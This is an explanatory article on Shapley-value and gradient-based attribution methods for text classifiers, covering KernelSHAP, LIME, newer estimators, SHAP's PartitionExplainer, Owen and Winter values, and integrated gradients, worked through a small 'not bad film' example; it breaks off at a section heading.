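Very small and very large sets have the highest weights. With 20 tokens, a text with one visible token has a weight of 0.05, and a text with ten visible tokens has a weight of about 0.000001, nearly 50,000 times less. Most of this difference arises because there are only 20 ways to choose one token but 184,756 ways to choose ten. The factor s × (M − s) accounts for the rest. The combined weight of all the ten-token sets is still less than a fifth of that of the one-token sets. This makes sense because a text with only one token visible, or only one hidden, shows that token's effect fairly directly, whereas the output for a text with half its tokens hidden mixes the effects of many.

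For s = 0 and s = M, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit has to be exact. The model's constant term φ(0) must therefore equal the base value, and the scores must sum to the output on the full text minus the base value. Software can impose these two constraints directly to avoid infinite weights.

We can't run the regression on all 2^M texts, so KernelSHAP uses a sample:

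1. Run the classifier on the full text and on the fully masked text.
2. Draw a set size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(M − s)], then choose s tokens at random to leave visible.
3. Run the classifier on that masked text, and repeat until the evaluation budget runs out.
4. Find the scores that minimize the squared differences between the outputs and the predictions of the additive model, subject to the two constraints.

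Step 2 already samples sets with high weights more often, so the regression in step 4 gives every sampled mask the same weight.

"Not bad film" has six partly masked versions, each with a weight of 1/3, and a regression on all six returns the exact Shapley values. If we draw only "not", "film" and their complements, "bad film" and "not bad", the regression has two estimates to fit for "not". The output for "not" is −1, which suggests a score of −1. The output for "bad film" is −4, which suggests a score of 7, since all three scores must sum to 3. The best fit is the average, 3. In the same way, "film" gets 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, which leaves −0.5 for "bad". We got the same scores from an ordering and its reverse, which pass through the same four partly masked texts.

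The two methods differ more on longer texts. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) write in *PolySHAP* that direct sampling methods use each output for at most two scores, while a regression uses it for all of them. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls than the older sampling method for similar accuracy. However, the regression has M − 1 free coefficients, so it needs at least that many different masks to determine the scores. With 200 masks and a review of 250 tokens, many different sets of scores would fit the outputs equally well.

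### How LIME's regression differs

LIME's regression also takes one model call per mask. But LIME is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour near the original text, so it gives more weight to masked texts that resemble the original. KernelSHAP gives nearly empty texts as much weight as nearly complete ones. LIME also penalizes complicated explanations and doesn't require the scores to sum to the change in output. In the version of LIME that Lundberg and Lee describe for text, each feature is a word count, so hiding a word removes all its occurrences at once.

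Suppose LIME weighted texts close to "not bad film" so heavily that only the full text and the three texts with one word hidden affected the fit. The regression would then give the scores from hiding one word at a time (7, 3 and 1), and the fitted model would predict −8 for the fully masked text, whose real value is 0. Those scores accurately describe the effect of hiding a single word, but they don't add up to the prediction. Wider weights would give different scores, and no theorem in LIME establishes that one width is correct.

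### Where the errors come from

KernelSHAP draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same text give different scores. Covert and Lee (2020) studied how quickly this variation shrinks in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The variance of the scores falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of masks. The typical error falls in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many model calls. Estimates that average over independent orderings improve at the same rate.

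Covert and Lee also asked whether KernelSHAP is biased, meaning wrong on average over many runs. They couldn't prove it either way, so they compared KernelSHAP with a version that is provably unbiased. KernelSHAP's bias was negligible, and nearly all its error was variance. The unbiased version needed at least 20 times as many samples on each of four tabular datasets. It calculates exactly how often each pair of features should be visible together, while KernelSHAP uses the frequencies in the sample. Using the sample's frequencies can be an advantage. For a purely additive classifier, KernelSHAP's regression would recover the scores exactly from a small number of masks, while the unbiased version's scores would still depend on which masks were drawn.

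These results lead to a practical stopping rule. The user estimates the standard deviation of each score during the run and stops when the largest one falls below a chosen fraction, say 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because the variance falls at a known rate, the user can also predict how many masks the run will need. If the largest standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 masks, reaching 1% will take about 25,000 masks in total.

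Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's rankings of tokens changed a lot from one random seed to another, and they think phrases are largely responsible. A few words together can decide the label, and the number of possible phrases grows quickly with the length of the text, but random masking ignores phrase boundaries. If half of a 100-token review is visible, a particular five-token phrase is intact in fewer than 3% of the masked texts.

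KernelSHAP samples very large sets often, which partly makes up for this. By Covert and Lee's formula, any two given tokens in a 100-token text are both visible in about 40% of the masks. But most of those masks hide very few tokens, so many other phrases are also intact, and the output gives little indication of which phrase mattered.

Ordering-based sampling has a related problem, because although every ordering eventually reveals the whole phrase, whichever word of the phrase comes last gets the credit for the joint effect. The words' scores settle only after many orderings, when each word has come last in some of them.

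### Pairing masks and sampling every size equally

Covert and Lee's main improvement was to pair each mask with its complement, which hides the visible tokens and reveals the hidden ones. On average across their datasets, none of which contained text, paired KernelSHAP reached the same accuracy with about a ninth of the samples. The reduction ranged from 2.5-fold on a genetic dataset to nearly 14-fold on a credit dataset.

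People used pairing for several years without a general explanation of why it worked. *PolySHAP* provided a partial one. It extends KernelSHAP's additive model with terms for groups of tokens, such as a coefficient that applies only when "not" and "bad" are both visible. It then divides each group's fitted coefficient equally among its members to get the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a model with a term for every pair of tokens. A 100-token text has 4,950 pairs, so fitting that model directly would take thousands of masks. Paired KernelSHAP accounts for the pairs without estimating their coefficients.

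*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. Any value function is the sum of an even part and an odd part. The even part is the average of the outputs for a set and its complement, so it is the same for both. The odd part is half the difference between those outputs, with opposite signs for the set and its complement. In the example, the output is −1 for "not" and −4 for "bad film", so the even part is −2.5 for both, and the odd part is 1.5 for "not" and −1.5 for "bad film".

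The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For a token i and a set S that doesn't contain it, let T be all the remaining tokens. In the even part, S with i added has the same value as T, and S alone has the same value as T with i added. Adding i to S therefore changes the value by the same amount as adding i to T, but with the opposite sign. The Shapley formula gives S and T the same weight, so the two changes cancel. Pairing masks separates the two parts, which prevents the even part from distorting the scores.

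Pairing isn't guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independently chosen masks. But unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes how KernelSHAP chooses its masks. In statistics, the leverage score of a data point measures how much influence it can have on a regression. Sampling points in proportion to their leverage scores gives a nearly optimal fit from a small sample, but calculating all 2^M scores would require the exponential computation that sampling is meant to avoid. Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a set of s tokens is 1/C(M, s). Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore choose a size from 1 to M − 1 with equal probability, then choose a random set of that size. With 20 tokens, about 30% of KernelSHAP's masks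 leave only one token visible or only one hidden, compared with about 11% of Leverage SHAP's. The regression then adjusts the weights so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the fit will be nearly as good as that of the regression on all 2^M texts. For a fixed accuracy and probability, the number of model calls grows in proportion to M log M, so doubling the length of a text slightly more than doubles it. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so a user can't calculate from it exactly how many calls a particular review needs. Musco and Witter note that later work proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

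A good fit gives more accurate scores for some classifiers than for others. The bound on the squared error includes a factor γ, which measures how much the best additive model misses relative to what it captures. γ is 0 for a purely additive classifier, but about 4.9 for "not bad film" because "not" reverses the effect of "bad". Musco and Witter found that errors were also larger in practice when γ was larger, so negation and other strong interactions make a text harder to explain by regression.

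On eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which already uses pairing and avoids repeated masks. Pairing accounted for most of the accuracy, reducing Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more in every setting. Musco and Witter tested tree-based models, whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly, so these results don't directly measure the gain for a transformer.

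### Estimators from 2026

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* also introduced OddSHAP, which models the odd part in more detail. OddSHAP first runs the classifier on paired masks and fits a set of decision trees to the outputs. The trees are quick to analyse and show which groups of tokens have the largest effects on the odd part. OddSHAP then fits a regression with a term for every token and each of the most important groups, using about ten model calls per term. The scores still sum to the output minus the base value.

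Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with other estimators on eight tasks. One was sentiment classification with DistilBERT, using 14-token excerpts from film reviews, which are short enough to compute exact Shapley values for. Each estimator could use 1,440 of the 16,384 masked versions of a text.

| Estimator | What it does with the outputs | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Averages contributions over orderings | 62 |
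| Leverage SHAP | Fits an additive model | 7.7 |
| OddSHAP | Adds selected odd interactions to the model | 4.6 |
| RegressionMSR | Fits decision trees, then corrects their errors by sampling | 3.1 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight tasks, but RegressionMSR was more accurate on this one. Replacing permutation sampling with regression gave the largest gain, reducing the squared error by a factor of eight. Using a more detailed model then reduced it by a further 40% to 60%. The test can't show whether these gains hold for reviews of several hundred tokens, where exact values are impractical to compute and 100 calls per token would add up to tens of thousands.

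Another method in the comparison assumes that groups of five or more features have no joint effect. It did very well on most of the tree-based models, but its squared error on DistilBERT was more than twice that of permutation sampling. Analysis confirmed that features interact in large groups much more in the neural networks than in the trees, so an estimator's results on tabular data are a poor guide to its accuracy on text.

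All these methods fix their rule for choosing masks before any outputs are available. An adaptive method can use early outputs to choose later masks. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outputs for untested masks and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks the pair of complementary masks that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier adaptive method from the same line of research needed up to 23 hours for 2,048 model calls, because it updated its statistical model after every call. ShapleyOG updates its settings only when the number of calls reaches a power of two, and it models only the odd part. With these and other changes, it runs 233 to 1,634 times faster than the earlier method, with similar accuracy.

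Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 tasks. It had the lowest average error at every budget and needed up to about half as many calls as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. The results were less clear on the one text task, which again used 14-token film-review excerpts. ShapleyOG's average rank there among seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 calls, improving to 1.7 with 8,192.

Choosing the masks also takes time. When one model call takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner, and ShapleyOG becomes faster only at about 0.1 seconds per call. BERT on a modern graphics processor takes about 0.01 seconds per masked text, so ShapleyOG would probably not save time with it. ShapleyOG is more promising for slow or expensive services, especially those that charge for each call.

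### Provable bounds from inside the network

A sampling estimate can come with a margin of error, but the true Shapley value may still lie outside it. Verified SHAP, the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues that computed exact values for 25 features, instead gives lower and upper limits that are certain to contain each true value.

We can bound the Shapley value of "bad" in "not bad film" by dividing the sets of other visible words into those without "not" and those with it. Each group has half the Shapley weight. "Bad" adds between −4 and −3 without "not" and exactly 3 with it, so its Shapley value lies between (−4 + 3)/2 = −0.5 and (−3 + 3)/2 = 0. The exact value is −0.17, which we could find by also dividing the first group by whether "film" is visible.

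In this example we found the limits by checking every set in each group. Verified SHAP avoids this by calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output for every mask in a group. It keeps dividing the groups with the widest ranges, which brings the limits closer together. A user can stop once the limits are close enough.

Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on small networks for tabular data and images, including fully connected, residual and convolutional ones. The algorithm computed exact scores for 64 image regions in 34 seconds on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, because the output was constant over many of the masks. On a dataset with 60 features, it found limits within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. But it failed to find tight limits on three datasets with fewer features, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how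 hard a problem is.

The tests didn't include transformers or text classifiers, and the method needs the network's weights, so it can't be used on black-box services. It could help to check estimators on small networks whose weights are available, as Boetius and colleagues did. Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP in their comparison, while the accuracy of the tree-based RegressionMSR varied widely across datasets.

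## SHAP's default for text, which splits the text into a tree

When a user passes a text pipeline to shap.Explainer, the SHAP library runs an algorithm called PartitionExplainer, which hides and reveals whole stretches of text before it gets to single tokens. The library uses KernelSHAP or plain random orderings for text only if the user asks for them. According to *Partition explainer*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, PartitionExplainer is the default only for text and images. The ferret library, which also explains text classifiers, uses the same algorithm by default, so scores published as "SHAP" may well come from PartitionExplainer.

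### Joining neighbouring tokens

The masker, which also writes the mask tokens, builds a binary tree over the text. It starts with each token as its own group and joins two neighbouring groups at a time until one group contains the whole text. A text of M tokens takes M − 1 joins, which the masker stores in a table. Each join has a row that lists the two groups, a distance between them and the number of tokens in the new group. PartitionExplainer never splits a joined group whose row has a negative distance, so a tree can keep the pieces of a word together.

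The tree is supposed to follow the structure of the sentence, according to the blog post *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, but the groups in SHAP's sentiment notebook follow it only roughly. Many are natural phrases, such as "to Star Trek" and "cheap cardboard sets,". But the tree splits the phrase "good TV sci-fi" in the first review across the groups "it is to good", "TV sci" and "-fi".

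### Splitting the group with the largest effect

An older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the file that contains the algorithm, has these steps:

1. Run the classifier on the fully masked text and on the full text. The difference between the outputs is the total credit, which at first belongs to the whole text as one group.
2. Split the text into its two main groups, and run the classifier with only the first visible and then with only the second visible.
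3. Calculate two effects for each half: the change in output when it appears while the other half is hidden, and the change when it appears while the other half is visible. Each effect gets a weight of one half.
4. Take the effect with the largest size after weighting and split its group in the same way, leaving the rest of the text as it was for that effect. The new effects get half the weight of the old one.
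5. Continue until the evaluation budget runs out or only single tokens remain. Divide any credit still on a group equally among its tokens.

Each split takes only two model calls, because the outputs with the whole group hidden and with the whole group visible are already known from earlier steps.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, write the calculation as a recursive formula, which they had not found in the published literature. Let T be a group with halves T₁ and T₂, let i be a token in T₁, and let Q be the set of visible tokens outside T. Then

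Ω(i; Q, T) = ½ Ω(i; Q, T₁) + ½ Ω(i; Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

and if T is a single token, or a group that the algorithm leaves whole,

Ω(i; Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|

The score of token i is Ω(i; ∅, all tokens).

In the older source code, the default budget is 500 model calls, and "auto" also sets it to 500. SHAP's current reference page lists "auto" as an option but gives no number. With a budget of 500, the first step uses two calls, and the other 498 are enough for 249 splits.

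One run produces scores for every class, but SHAP chooses the next group to split based on whichever class has the largest change in output. With a six-emotion classifier, for example, many of the splits could go to phrases that affect "joy", leaving less detail for a user who wants to know about "sadness".

The code uses random numbers only to break ties, so two runs on the same text should give nearly the same scores, unlike two runs of KernelSHAP. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because both runs leave the same groups unsplit. A better check is to double the budget and see which scores change.

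### The tree for "not bad film"

Suppose the masker joins "not" with "bad" and then joins the pair with "film". The first split divides the credit between the pair and "film". Revealing "not bad" raises the log-odds by 2 if "film" is hidden and by 3 if it is visible, so the pair gets the average, 2.5. Revealing "film" adds 0 if the pair is hidden and 1 if it is visible, so "film" gets 0.5.

If the budget ends there, "not" and "bad" get 1.25 each. With two more calls, the algorithm splits the pair with "film" visible, because the pair adds 3 in that case and only 2 with "film" hidden. With "film" visible, "not" adds 0 or 7, depending on whether "bad" is visible, for an average of 3.5, and "bad" adds −4 or 3, for an average of −0.5. The last two calls split the pair with "film" hidden, where "not" adds an average of 2 and "bad" an average of 0.

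| Model calls used | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 (full tree) | 2.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 2.83 | −0.17 | 0.33 |

"Bad" goes from +1.25 to −0.25 as the budget grows from four calls to eight. Every row sums to 3, because the effects of a group's two halves always add up to the effect of the group.

More model calls bring the scores closer to those from the full tree, but even those differ from the Shapley values. The full tree gives "film" a score of 0.5, while its Shapley value is 0.33.

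SHAP also has a setting, fixed_context, that needs fewer model calls because it measures each half either only with the other half hidden or only with it visible. SHAP then splits each group only once, so a text of M tokens takes 2M calls whatever the shape of the tree. If the rest of the text stays visible, the single-token effects are the scores from hiding one token at a time (7, 3 and 1 in this example). The algorithm then corrects the total by dividing each interaction equally among the tokens of the group where it arose, which gives 3.17, −0.83 and 0.67 after six calls. A disabled line in the older code would have made this setting the default for text, with a comment that it errs on the side of speed.

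### Phrases whose tokens share one score

Leftover credit is easy to find in the sentiment notebook. SHAP's log-odds plot of the first review shows "characters cannot be overcome with" as a single item labelled "−0.661 / 5". The −0.661 is split equally among the five tokens, so each gets about −0.13, and "with" appears to count against the film as much as "cannot" does.

The review has 129 positions, including the start and end markers, but the plot shows only 47 separate scores. The plotting function merges tokens into phrases using its own threshold, so the displayed groups are a good but inexact guide to where splitting stopped. Most of the single tokens are near the end of the text, in and around "who think Babylon 5 is good sci-fi", where "good" has its own score of 1.42. The earlier "good" belongs to the group "it is to good", which has a total score of 1.45, so it gets 0.36, the same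 as "to". A reader could easily conclude that the later "good" affected the classifier's output four times as much as the earlier one, but the 0.36 is just a quarter of the phrase's score.

The groups also depend on the output scale. The probability run uses the same tokenizer and text, so the tree is the same, but the effects differ in size and the algorithm splits different groups. In that run, the first review gets 62 separate scores. "Cannot" has its own score of −0.008 and "characters" has −0.001, while only "be overcome with" still shares a score. In the second review, "hardly profound" shares a score of −1.06 on the log-odds scale, or −0.53 per word, while on the probability scale "hardly" gets −0.035 and "profound" gets −0.018.

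The algorithm ranks a group by its net effect, so if a phrase contains a strongly positive word and a strongly negative one that cancel, it ranks low and the algorithm may never split it. Both words then score about zero. "I tried to like this" could be such a phrase. Its score in the log-odds run is −0.041, or −0.008 per token, which we would see if none of its words mattered, but also if "like" and "tried" had strong, opposite effects.

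SHAP's developers accept leftover credit for text because a score for a contiguous piece of text is meaningful. For tables, where the columns in a group may be only loosely related, SHAP defaults to other algorithms that never leave credit on a group. The developers' argument is reasonable for "cheap cardboard sets" but less so for "it is to good". In both cases, it is safer to read a shared score as one score for the phrase than to divide it by the number of tokens, which adds no information.

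### How many calls the full tree takes

Suppose the tree is balanced, so that every split divides a group into equal halves and the number of tokens is a power of two. Each split takes two calls. The first split produces two groups, and the algorithm has to split each one in two situations, which makes four splits. The next level has four groups with four situations each, which makes 16 splits. The number of splits quadruples at each level.

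Rashid and colleagues express this as a recurrence. If a(d) is the number of calls for a tree with d levels of splits, then a(0) = 0 and

a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2

This gives 2, 10, 42, 170 and so on. The solution is a(d) = 2(4^d − 1)/3. (The solution printed in the paper has d − 1 in place of d, which would make the cost of a two-token text zero.) Since M = 2^d, we can write the total as

2(M² − 1)/3 + 2

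where the last 2 is for the fully masked and full texts. Doubling the length of the text makes the full calculation about four times as expensive.

| Tokens | All masked versions | Calls for the full tree | Share of the split calls that 498 calls cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 170 + 2 | 100% |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 682 + 2 | 73% |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2,730 + 2 | 18% |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10,922 + 2 | 4.6% |
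| 256 | 1.2 × 10^77 | 43,690 + 2 | 1.1% |

This method needs far fewer calls than exact Shapley values, but a budget of 500 calls still covers the full tree only up to about 27 tokens. For a 128-token text, completing the first four levels takes 170 calls and leaves groups of eight tokens. Completing five levels would take 682, which is over budget. The algorithm goes down to single tokens where the effects are large, instead of completing one level at a time, so it has to leave long phrases whole elsewhere, as it did in the notebook's 129-position review.

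Real text trees are not balanced, because sentences and phrases differ in length. This increases the number of calls, since a group that lies k splits below the top needs splitting in 2^k situations. In the worst case, the tree splits off one token at a time, and its full expansion takes 2^M calls, one for every masked version of the text. The tree for "not bad film" has this shape, so it took all eight calls. With 16 tokens, a balanced tree needs 172 calls and a one-at-a-time tree needs 65,536. SHAP's reference page gives a quadratic running time only for a balanced tree. A text tree will usually fall between the two, so the figures in the table should be treated as the low end for texts of those lengths.

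### Owen values and Winter values

SHAP's developers describe the results as Owen values. In a master's thesis on PartitionExplainer, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Fulop (2024) argues that they are instead a special case of Winter values. Both kinds of value come from game theory and restrict which orderings count.

Guillermo Owen's 1977 value is for players who belong to groups. It averages a player's marginal contributions over only the orderings in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. For "not bad film" with "not" and "bad" as a group, four of the six orderings qualify. The other two put "film" between "not" and "bad". Averaging over the four gives 2.75, −0.25 and 0.5, the same values the full tree gave.

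Eyal Winter's 1989 value extends this to groups within groups. It uses only orderings that keep every group together at every level, so the words of a phrase are added consecutively, as are the phrases of a sentence, and so on upwards. In a binary tree, the only choice left is which half of each group comes first. A 16-token text has 15 such choices, so 2^15 = 32,768 of its roughly 21 trillion orderings are permitted.

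Owen and Winter values are the same when there is only one level of groups. A text tree has many levels, so Fulop is right on the usual definitions. The dispute is only about the name, though, because SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook defines Owen values as applying Shapley's rule repeatedly to nested groups, which is what Fulop calls a Winter value. Fulop thinks the confusion arose because game theorists often describe Winter values as recursive Owen values.

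The SHAP library now includes Fulop's terminology and the code from the thesis. In June 2025, SHAP version 0.48.0 added CoalitionExplainer, which calculates Winter values for groups with any number of members. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* now labels PartitionExplainer's results "Binary Winter values", while the reference page still uses "Owen values". With CoalitionExplainer, a user could group the words of a review by hand and divide the credit for a four-word phrase directly among its words. The computation at each level grows exponentially with the number of members, so this is practical only for small groups.

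### What the tree changes

Because the orderings are restricted, the algorithm never runs the classifier on many of the possible masked texts. With four tokens in a balanced tree, it uses 12 of the 16 masked versions, leaving out the four that show exactly one token from each half. For the same reason, it tests each token in a 128-token text in only 128 different settings, with every group on another branch either entirely visible or entirely hidden.

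The tree suits text because it keeps more phrases intact than random masks do. Yang and colleagues attributed part of KernelSHAP's instability to random masks, which break up phrases. When SHAP uses the tree to score a word at the start of a review, it never breaks up a phrase at the end. Fulop similarly argues that, for data in general, hiding related features together produces inputs closer to the model's training data.

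Fulop tested this with a deceptive model for criminal-justice data. The model bases its predictions entirely on race unless an input looks artificial, in which case it behaves differently to mislead explanation methods. KernelSHAP gave large scores to several other features. PartitionExplainer revealed the dependence on race, but it also gave large scores to some irrelevant features. Fulop notes that this was only one kind of attack. The data was a table with a handful of columns, and PartitionExplainer's advantage may be smaller for text, because a review with half its sentences replaced by mask tokens still looks artificial.

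The tree breaks the symmetry of Shapley values, so interchangeable words can get different values. Suppose a classifier lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 4 if it finds at least one of the words "dull", "slow" and "boring", and ignores any repetition. Each word has a Shapley value of −1.33. But if the tree joins "dull" with "slow" and then adds "boring", whichever side comes first gets the whole −4. Averaged over both orders, "boring" gets −2 and the pair gets −2, which is −1 for each word in the pair. "Boring" then appears to matter twice as much as "dull" only because of its place in the tree.

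Winter values satisfy a weaker form of symmetry. Two interchangeable tokens, or two interchangeable groups of tokens, get equal scores if the tree joins them directly. The other three properties of the Shapley value hold if the algorithm expands the full tree. If it stops early, efficiency still holds, but a token that never affects the output can get a share of its phrase's credit, which violates the dummy property. Additivity also fails, because the choice of groups to split depends on the outputs.

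Fulop argues that unequal scores can be an improvement. In one example from the thesis, a model needs feature 3 together with either feature 1 or feature 2, which are interchangeable parts of an image. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Grouping the first two features gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the image gets the same total credit as feature 3, which Fulop considers closer to how the model works. A related reason SHAP's developers give for using a tree is that a group's total doesn't depend on what happens when the group is broken up. In "not bad film", the pair's total is 2.5 before and after the algorithm splits it.

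This argument is good when each group contains features that serve the same purpose. But the text masker groups tokens by position, so it can separate similar words, such as "dull" in the first sentence of a review and "boring" in the last. The fact that one word is in a longer sentence is no particular reason to give the two different shares.

A different tree also gives different scores for the same outputs. Grammatically, "bad film" is the phrase in "not bad film", and "not" modifies it. With that tree, the full expansion gives 3 for "not", −0.25 for "bad" and 0.25 for "film". After four calls, "bad" and "film" would have zero each, because revealing the pair lowers the log-odds by 4 without "not" and raises it by 4 with "not". (The algorithm would not overlook the pair, since it ranks the two effects separately and both are large.)

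### How far the scores are from Shapley values

The difference is often minor on small problems. Fulop compared the two kinds of value for 100 predictions from a house-price model with eight features and found them very close in most cases. For an additive model the two are identical, because each token contributes the same amount regardless of which other tokens are present.

SHAP's demonstration, which uses the same housing data, attributes the closeness to the tree always measuring a feature with everything else hidden and with everything else visible, two results that are supposed to limit the feature's score. They don't in general. In "not bad film", the word "film" adds 0 when everything else is hidden and 1 when everything else is visible, but it subtracts 1 when only "bad" is visible. A token could even add nothing in both of the cases the tree always measures and still have a large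 effect when only some of the other tokens are visible. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among large groups of features are stronger in transformers than in tree-based models, so closeness on eight housing features is weak evidence about a 128-token review.

For long texts, the unsplit groups are probably a bigger problem than the missing orderings, and the quality of the tree affects how serious that problem is. Rashid and colleagues studied this with images. By default, PartitionExplainer cuts an image into rectangles. Their method instead joins neighbouring regions of similar colour, so the groups tend to follow the outlines of objects. It then uses the same splitting procedure.

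One test, on 574 photographs, replaced the classifier with a simple additive function that returns the share of an object's pixels that are visible. Both trees would give the same scores for this function with an unlimited budget, so any difference between them must come from stopping early. The colour-based tree did better at all three budgets (100, 500 and 1,000 calls). In a separate test with a real image classifier and 100 calls, removing colour from the joining rule reduced the best overlap between the highlighted region and the object by 24%.

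The equivalent for text would be a tree that follows grammar more closely and keeps "good TV sci-fi" together. Fulop suggests linguistic part–whole structures for future work. With a better tree, SHAP would isolate the important phrases sooner within the same 500 calls, but most of a long review's tree would still be unexpanded.

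## How gradient and attention methods score every token in a few passes

Someone who runs a transformer classifier on their own machine can use the gradient of the output with respect to every number inside the network and the attention weights calculated while processing the text, neither of which a black-box user can see. Methods based on gradients or attention weights can score all the tokens of a text with one or two passes, or a few dozen for the more careful versions.

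### One backward pass for all tokens

A backward pass computes the gradients for all the input numbers at once, because those gradients share most of their intermediate calculations. A 20-token text enters DistilBERT as 20 vectors of 768 numbers, or 15,360 numbers in total. Measuring each gradient separately, by changing one number slightly and running the model again, would take 15,360 extra forward passes.

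Suppose a tiny network computes h = a × b and then y = 3h, with a = 2 and b = 5. The output y changes three times as fast as h, and h changes five times as fast as a and twice as fast as b. Multiplying these rates gives gradients of 15 for a and 6 for b. The software works backward from the output, so it computes the 3 once and uses it for both. In a transformer, it does the same for millions of numbers, layer by layer, until it has 768 gradients for each token.

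The gradient calculation stops at the token vectors, or embeddings, because they can change by any small amount, while the token integers that come before them can't. Each integer is only a row number in the embedding table. Tokens 2,000 and 2,001 may have nothing in common, and there is no token 2,000.5, so a gradient with respect to the integer would be meaningless.

A slightly changed embedding of "bad" is not the embedding of any word, so the gradient describes how the network would respond to an input that no text can produce. SHAP measures the effect of removing the whole token, which is closer to what most people mean by a word's contribution.

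### From 768 gradients to one score

The goal is one score per token. Let x(i, k) be the k-th number in the embedding of token i, F the output we want to explain, and g(i, k) the gradient of F with respect to x(i, k).

Saliency measures the size of the gradient and ignores its direction. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use two versions:

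saliency(i) = Σ over k of |g(i, k)|, or Σ over k of g(i, k)²

They chose these because the scores of word pieces add up to a score for the whole word. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the number it belongs to:

gradient × input(i) = Σ over k of g(i, k) × x(i, k)

For an embedding with two numbers, (2, 3), and gradients (0.5, −0.2), saliency is 0.7 (the sum of absolute values) or 0.29 (the sum of squares), and gradient × input is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Saliency is never negative, so a word that counts strongly against "positive" can score as high as one that counts strongly for it. Gradient × input can be positive or negative. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* explains it with a linear model, where the gradient is a feature's coefficient, and the coefficient times the feature's value is the feature's contribution to the output. A transformer is far from linear, so its gradient × input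 scores generally don't add up to the output.

Both methods examine the network at a single point, where the output may be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This failure is known as saturation. Redundant wording such as "dreadful, just awful" could saturate a classifier in this way, and it also defeats methods that hide one token at a time.

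Taking the gradient of the probability instead of the log-odds adds a second kind of saturation. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. At p = 0.9995 that factor is about 0.0005, so every score is tiny. The tokens' ranking doesn't change, because the factor is the same for all of them.

Gradients can also be noisy. For example, the graph of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line with slope 1, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11 as x changes. Deep networks can have small ripples like this. When Arras and colleagues plotted token scores for the language model Llama-3.2-1B, the plots for saliency and gradient × input looked very noisy.

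SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model. The user has to choose how much to blur. The usual variant averages absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any blurred model.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' answer to saturation is to measure the gradient along a whole path. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′ that is supposed to contain no information, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradients on the way:

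IG(i) = Σ over k of (x(i, k) − x′(i, k)) × ∫ from α = 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i, k) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. At α = 0.5, every embedding is halfway between its baseline and its real value. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

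The scores of all the tokens sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and that corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. It holds because the gradients, each multiplied by how fast its number is changing, add up to the output's rate of change along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. When we reduce each token to one score, completeness still holds only if we add the 768 signed products. Some people take the length of the 768-number vector instead, which discards the sign and means the scores no longer sum to F(x) − F(x′).

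Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was highly nonlinear. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the sum reduces to gradient × input.

Captum's *Layer Attribution* lists a default of 50 steps for its path methods. It also lists an optional "convergence delta", the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output that the sum should equal. If the delta is large, more steps are needed. A small delta is reassuring but doesn't prove that each score is accurate, since errors in different tokens can cancel.

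### Choosing a baseline

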